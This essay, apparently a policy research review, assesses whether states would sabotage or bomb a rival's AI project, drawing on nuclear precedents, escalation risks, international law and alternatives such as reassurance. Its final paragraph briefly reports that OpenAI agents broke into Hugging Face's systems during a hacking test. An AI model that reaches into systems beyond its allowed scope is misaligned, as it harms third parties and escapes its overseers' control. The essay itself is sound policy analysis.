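Of the possible responses, concealment has the most support from the nuclear cases. Iraq hid its enrichment work after 1981, and Iran has not said where its uranium went. An AI developer can hardly hide a campus that draws a gigawatt, but it can hide what the chips are doing. Satellite images cannot show whether a model is answering customers or designing its successor. Much of what the public knows about automated research comes from the companies themselves, and a company that thought a published percentage might provoke an attack would have a reason to publish a lower one, or none. Arnold expects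 governments to spread false information that understates their progress, and Wildeford and Delaney list deliberate obscurity as part of a risky alternative to accepting MAIM.

The analogy with Iraq is weaker in one respect, because AI companies compete for customers and investors by advertising what their models can do, whereas Saddam Hussein had no such reason to publicize his centrifuges. Some leading Chinese firms also release their models openly. An AI project would become as opaque as Iraq's program only if military secrecy replaced commercial secrecy, and a threat of attack is one of the things most likely to cause that.

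The developer could instead accept inspection, as MAIM's proponents hope. But neither the attacks on Iran nor the threats since have made it more open, partly because it fears that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets.

Inspection has some support even without a threat of attack. Anthropic has called for a verifiable way for several laboratories in several countries to slow or pause together, because a company that paused alone would only change who was in the lead. Delaney likewise argues that without confidence in verification, each side would be tempted to break out first. A company cannot commit its government to such a plan, and Washington and Beijing would both have to want it. But fear of falling behind a rival that has not really stopped may be a better reason to let inspectors in than fear of sabotage, because inspection eases the first fear and can make the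 second worse.

A state that admitted inspectors could still hide part of its program, as Iraq did for almost ten years while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI developer might likewise declare its largest data centers but run its most advanced research on undeclared chips. It would need far fewer chips for this if its researchers had found a more efficient method, which inspectors could not detect from an inventory of hardware.

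## Would leaders attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project, and what would follow?

None of the states whose nuclear programs were attacked had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. The United States and China, which lead in AI, each have enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other's cities. The closest precedents are therefore attacks that leaders considered but never carried out. American officials thought about bombing China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, and in 1969 Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if the Soviet Union did so.

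### Why nobody bombed China

President Kennedy worried enough about a Chinese bomb to order a huge intelligence effort. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes U-2 flights, satellite photography and talks with the Soviet Union about acting together. At a White House meeting on 21 June 1963, officials raised the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded this in his journal, but the State Department's published history omits it, according to Unredacted's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014). The next month Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike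 in mind.

Under Lyndon Johnson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied military options that included nuclear weapons, and the CIA plotted covert action against the test site at Lop Nor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, the national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. American officials sounded out Moscow again, but the Soviets weren't interested.

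American analysts also knew too little about the targets. In July 1963 they had identified one Chinese reactor and could not rule out another, according to *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, reproduced by the State Department. They thought that after a first test, the known reactor could supply material for only one or two crude weapons a year. China's first bomb turned out to use enriched uranium, so destroying that reactor would not have prevented it.

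On 15 September 1964 Bundy had lunch with Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA Director John McCone. According to the National Security Archive, Bundy's memorandum shows that the administration had provisionally ruled out a preemptive strike. The four men would rather let China test than attack it without provocation, though they would reconsider if fighting with China broke out for another reason. They still wanted to raise the matter with Moscow, but it is unclear whether Rusk ever seriously discussed it with the Soviet ambassador.

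China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had disagreed about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) judges that early assessments by RAND and the State Department's intelligence bureau proved more accurate than an "overwrought" Pentagon scenario. Johnson's advisers therefore avoided a war over a threat that was smaller than the keenest advocates of a strike believed.

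By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River that March. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Nixon administration gave him no encouragement and in September said publicly that it would be deeply concerned if the quarrel grew into a wider war. Days later the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing's airport, and border talks opened in October.

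Historians still argue about whether Moscow meant to attack or only to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If Moscow wanted talks, the threat worked, but it did not stop China's nuclear program. China moved more of its defense industry into the remote interior. It also improved relations with the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

### What would make a leader attack

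Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when competition over AGI might lead to such an attack. RAND later published their study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They name four variables:

- what shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available ways of preventing it would work
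- what those would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

In 1964, most of these factors favored restraint. Some US officials expected China's bomb to change little. A strike might also have missed part of the program, and it could have started a war.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is more likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country to adopt AGI to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders have time to catch up and less reason to use force.

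Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that advisers who convince a president that AGI will transform the world may also make an attack more likely. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) similarly reports that, in an exercise RAND ran for policy experts, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. A more aggressive response need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their choices.

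Whether a leader would attack depends heavily on that leader's beliefs. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader is equally afraid of nuclear war and of subjugation by a rival with superintelligence, and thinks an attack has a 50% chance of permanently stopping the rival's project and a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war.

| What the leader believes about the rival | Risk of disaster without an attack | Risk with an attack |
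|---|---|---|
| 80% likely to gain decisive superiority, and 50% likely to abuse it | 40% | 24% |
| The same, but certain to abuse it if it survives an attack | 40% | 43% |
| 10% likely to gain decisive superiority, and 20% likely to abuse it | 2% | 6% |

The 24% in the top row is the 5% risk of nuclear war, plus the 40% risk of subjugation if there is no nuclear war and the attack fails. A leader with the beliefs in the top row would attack and one with the beliefs in the bottom row would not, although both agree about how well the attack would work and how likely it is to start a nuclear war. The middle row shows the danger of a failed attack, which may leave the rival just as strong and much more hostile. An attack that only delays the project would have the same effect if the rival eventually completed it.

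Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. Judging by the variables they use, this may be because a country that already had AGI might have better weapons and defenses, so it would lose less in an attack and be more likely to succeed. A country that was behind would be attacking a stronger opponent.

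The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. This suggests that even a country with a clear advantage may not want to start a war. A government might be more tempted to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly, though, if it could disable a rival's computers without killing anyone.

### Is conflict the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" (quoted in Mazarr). In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme of published views on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette at the low extreme.

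Part of this gap arises because Burdette and Demelash estimate the chance of war, while MAIM relies mainly on covert sabotage and treats bombing as a last resort. Both predictions could be right if American and Chinese hackers regularly spoiled each other's training runs without armed conflict.

Whether leaders would attack also depends on what they believe and how much risk they will accept. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop a rival's project. They also find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless.

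Rendall and his coauthors don't rule out an attack on a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. They cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles on the island. They think a leader might run a similar risk, especially if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself very quickly. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Kennedy had photographs of recognizable weapons, and he chose a blockade and a deal over the air strike some of his advisers wanted. An intelligence explosion would be much harder to photograph, and it would be much harder to agree on what removing one would mean.

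*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to fight before the United States gains that advantage. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that any leader holds those beliefs.

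Leaders could also be wrong to fear that a rival's AGI would let it disarm them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons around at random and disconnect its systems from networks. Karl Mueller responds to this kind of reassurance by arguing that leaders act on what they believe, so a false fear of being disarmed could still cause an attack.

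Two other contributors disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far a rival has got, so she thinks a fast, open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed encourages developers to cut corners, and a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel it had to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness as well as speed, and governments that fear attack are unlikely to be open.

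The low estimate is better supported for open war. Nuclear-armed states have been very cautious about attacking each other's homelands, and Mazarr finds little sign that American or Chinese officials expect a sudden defeat. But the estimate depends on what officials currently expect, and that could change within months if AI progress sped up.

### How an attack could escalate

An attack would probably begin with sabotage meant to go unnoticed. Mueller points out that a large missile strike would be obvious, but cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. If the victim did notice, it would first have to work out who was responsible, and it could accuse the wrong country or blame a foreign power for its own engineers' mistake.

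If the victim was sure who had attacked it, it might retaliate in kind. Sabotaging the attacker's project would punish the attacker and also keep it from pulling ahead. Both governments would then be searching their own networks for intruders while breaking into each other's. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because cyberattacks can be secret, a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Each side might therefore enter the confrontation expecting to win.

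Bombing data centers would be a much bigger step. Even a strike on a few campuses would mean sending missiles or bombers into the territory of a nuclear power, and radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries. The victim might have only minutes to decide how to respond. Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, answered the bombing of February 2026 by attacking American forces and the countries hosting them around the Gulf. China or the United States could retaliate far more heavily with conventional weapons alone.

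War could also start over Taiwan. The island's disputed status already threatens to draw the United States and China into a conflict, and its chip factories give each side another reason to fight over it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

The danger of nuclear use would be greatest if one side believed that its rival's AI could soon disarm it, because that side would have a reason to use its weapons before losing them. A weaker state might also let machines make some launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Patell and Guest write that a government that feared for its country's survival could consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking.

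Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other and stopped. Soviet and Chinese troops fought in 1969, and India and Pakistan have fought limited battles since both tested bombs in 1998. In those conflicts, however, either side could stop without giving up much. A government that thought it was about to become permanently helpless would have less reason to stop.

### What the law allows

International law has separate rules for whether a state may use force and for what it may attack once fighting has begun. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force, while Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments and lawyers read those words literally, while others accept anticipatory self-defense in cases that meet the *Caroline* test.

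Training an AI model isn't an armed attack, and a state that attacked a rival's AI project would struggle to say when or how the rival would have attacked it. Its best argument would be that it had no later chance to defend itself. Some governments and lawyers consider this when judging whether a threat is imminent, and supporters of MAIM could claim that an intelligence recursion would end the last chance to act. Israel made a similar argument for its raid on Osirak, but the Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487. The United States or China could veto such a resolution about its own attack, though other governments could still impose sanctions or refuse the use of their bases.

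Covert sabotage is harder to classify because governments disagree about whether a cyberattack that destroys nothing physical counts as a use of force. Sabotaging a training run this way might therefore be illegal on other grounds, such as interference in another state's affairs, without giving the victim a right to respond with military force.

Once an armed conflict exists, the law of armed conflict applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this law to data centers. A data center is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The site itself must serve the military now or be expected to. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target, and a data center does not become one just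 because an army later used a model trained there.

When there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the site as civilian, so it has to establish the site's military role before it fires. But Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard had struck the centers "to identify the role" they played in supporting the enemy.

These rules would make it hard to justify bombing a campus that was training a commercial model, because a possible future military advantage isn't enough. But commercial and military AI are becoming harder to separate. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Just Security reports that Claude remained in American military systems during the war with Iran. A data center that runs a commercial model for military operations would probably be a lawful target.

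Many sites would serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that if part of a building is a military objective, the whole building is, and that an attacker need not count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage and, if it can, use a narrower method, such as a cyberattack on particular servers. The American position would make it easier for China to justify bombing a shared data center in the United States.

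On either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable indirect harm, such as patients dying because a hospital lost its computing services. It need not count inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance. Governments also have to take feasible steps to protect their own civilians. South Korea, for example, keeps sensitive defense documents in a separate military data center.

### Alternatives to attack

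Mueller sorts ways to avert an attack into three groups. A state can make the attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival enough that the rival would rather not attack. Most alternatives to MAIM combine these.

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise restraint as one part of a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The two countries might also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He concedes that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. The United States would therefore also spy closely on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never fell far behind, and make its society and data centers harder to disrupt. It would keep the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools.

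Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy combines a resilient AI industry with defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that the United States could survive a rival's progress without having to stop it. They prioritize avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes and keeping as many choices open as possible for later leaders, and do not present the strategy as a way to win or slow the race.

Judging by the invented numbers above, neither resilience nor reassurance would do much alone to deter a leader who is convinced of the danger. If hardening cut an attack's chance of success from one half to one fifth, the leader in the top row would still attack, because attacking would lower the risk of disaster from 40% to about 35%. With reassurance alone, the leader would attack unless the perceived chance of abuse fell from 50% to below 12%. With hardening as well, it would have to fall only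 to about 26%.

Reassurance is the harder of the two. Patell and Guest explain that a promise may not bind a country that later becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Penalties that look large now, such as a damaged reputation or lost money, could seem trivial to a government with superintelligence. Its leaders may also be replaced or change their minds. Some of the remedies they examine would limit what the United States could do, for example by building respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems. They admit that reassurance would probably fail if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain decisive superiority and wanted to use it. But real governments are unsure of both and might expect to catch up later, so modest measures could be enough to prevent an attack.

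Others would add a clearer threat of retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for the United States to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals model weights or attacks its AI infrastructure. The detailed policy would stay mostly secret, with a shorter, vaguer public version to influence adversaries. This approach would address attacks on American projects without threatening other countries' projects, but it would do little against an attacker the United States couldn't identify.

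An agreement between the superpowers would go further than any of these. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. But in June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) reported little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China.

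The United States and China have since agreed to talk about AI. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The talks are not publicly known to have produced a promise to refrain from sabotage.

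The incident channel could still make an accidental war less likely. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have good reason to suspect an attack by the US government. A warning through the channel might persuade it otherwise, if Washington knew what had happened and was willing to admit it.
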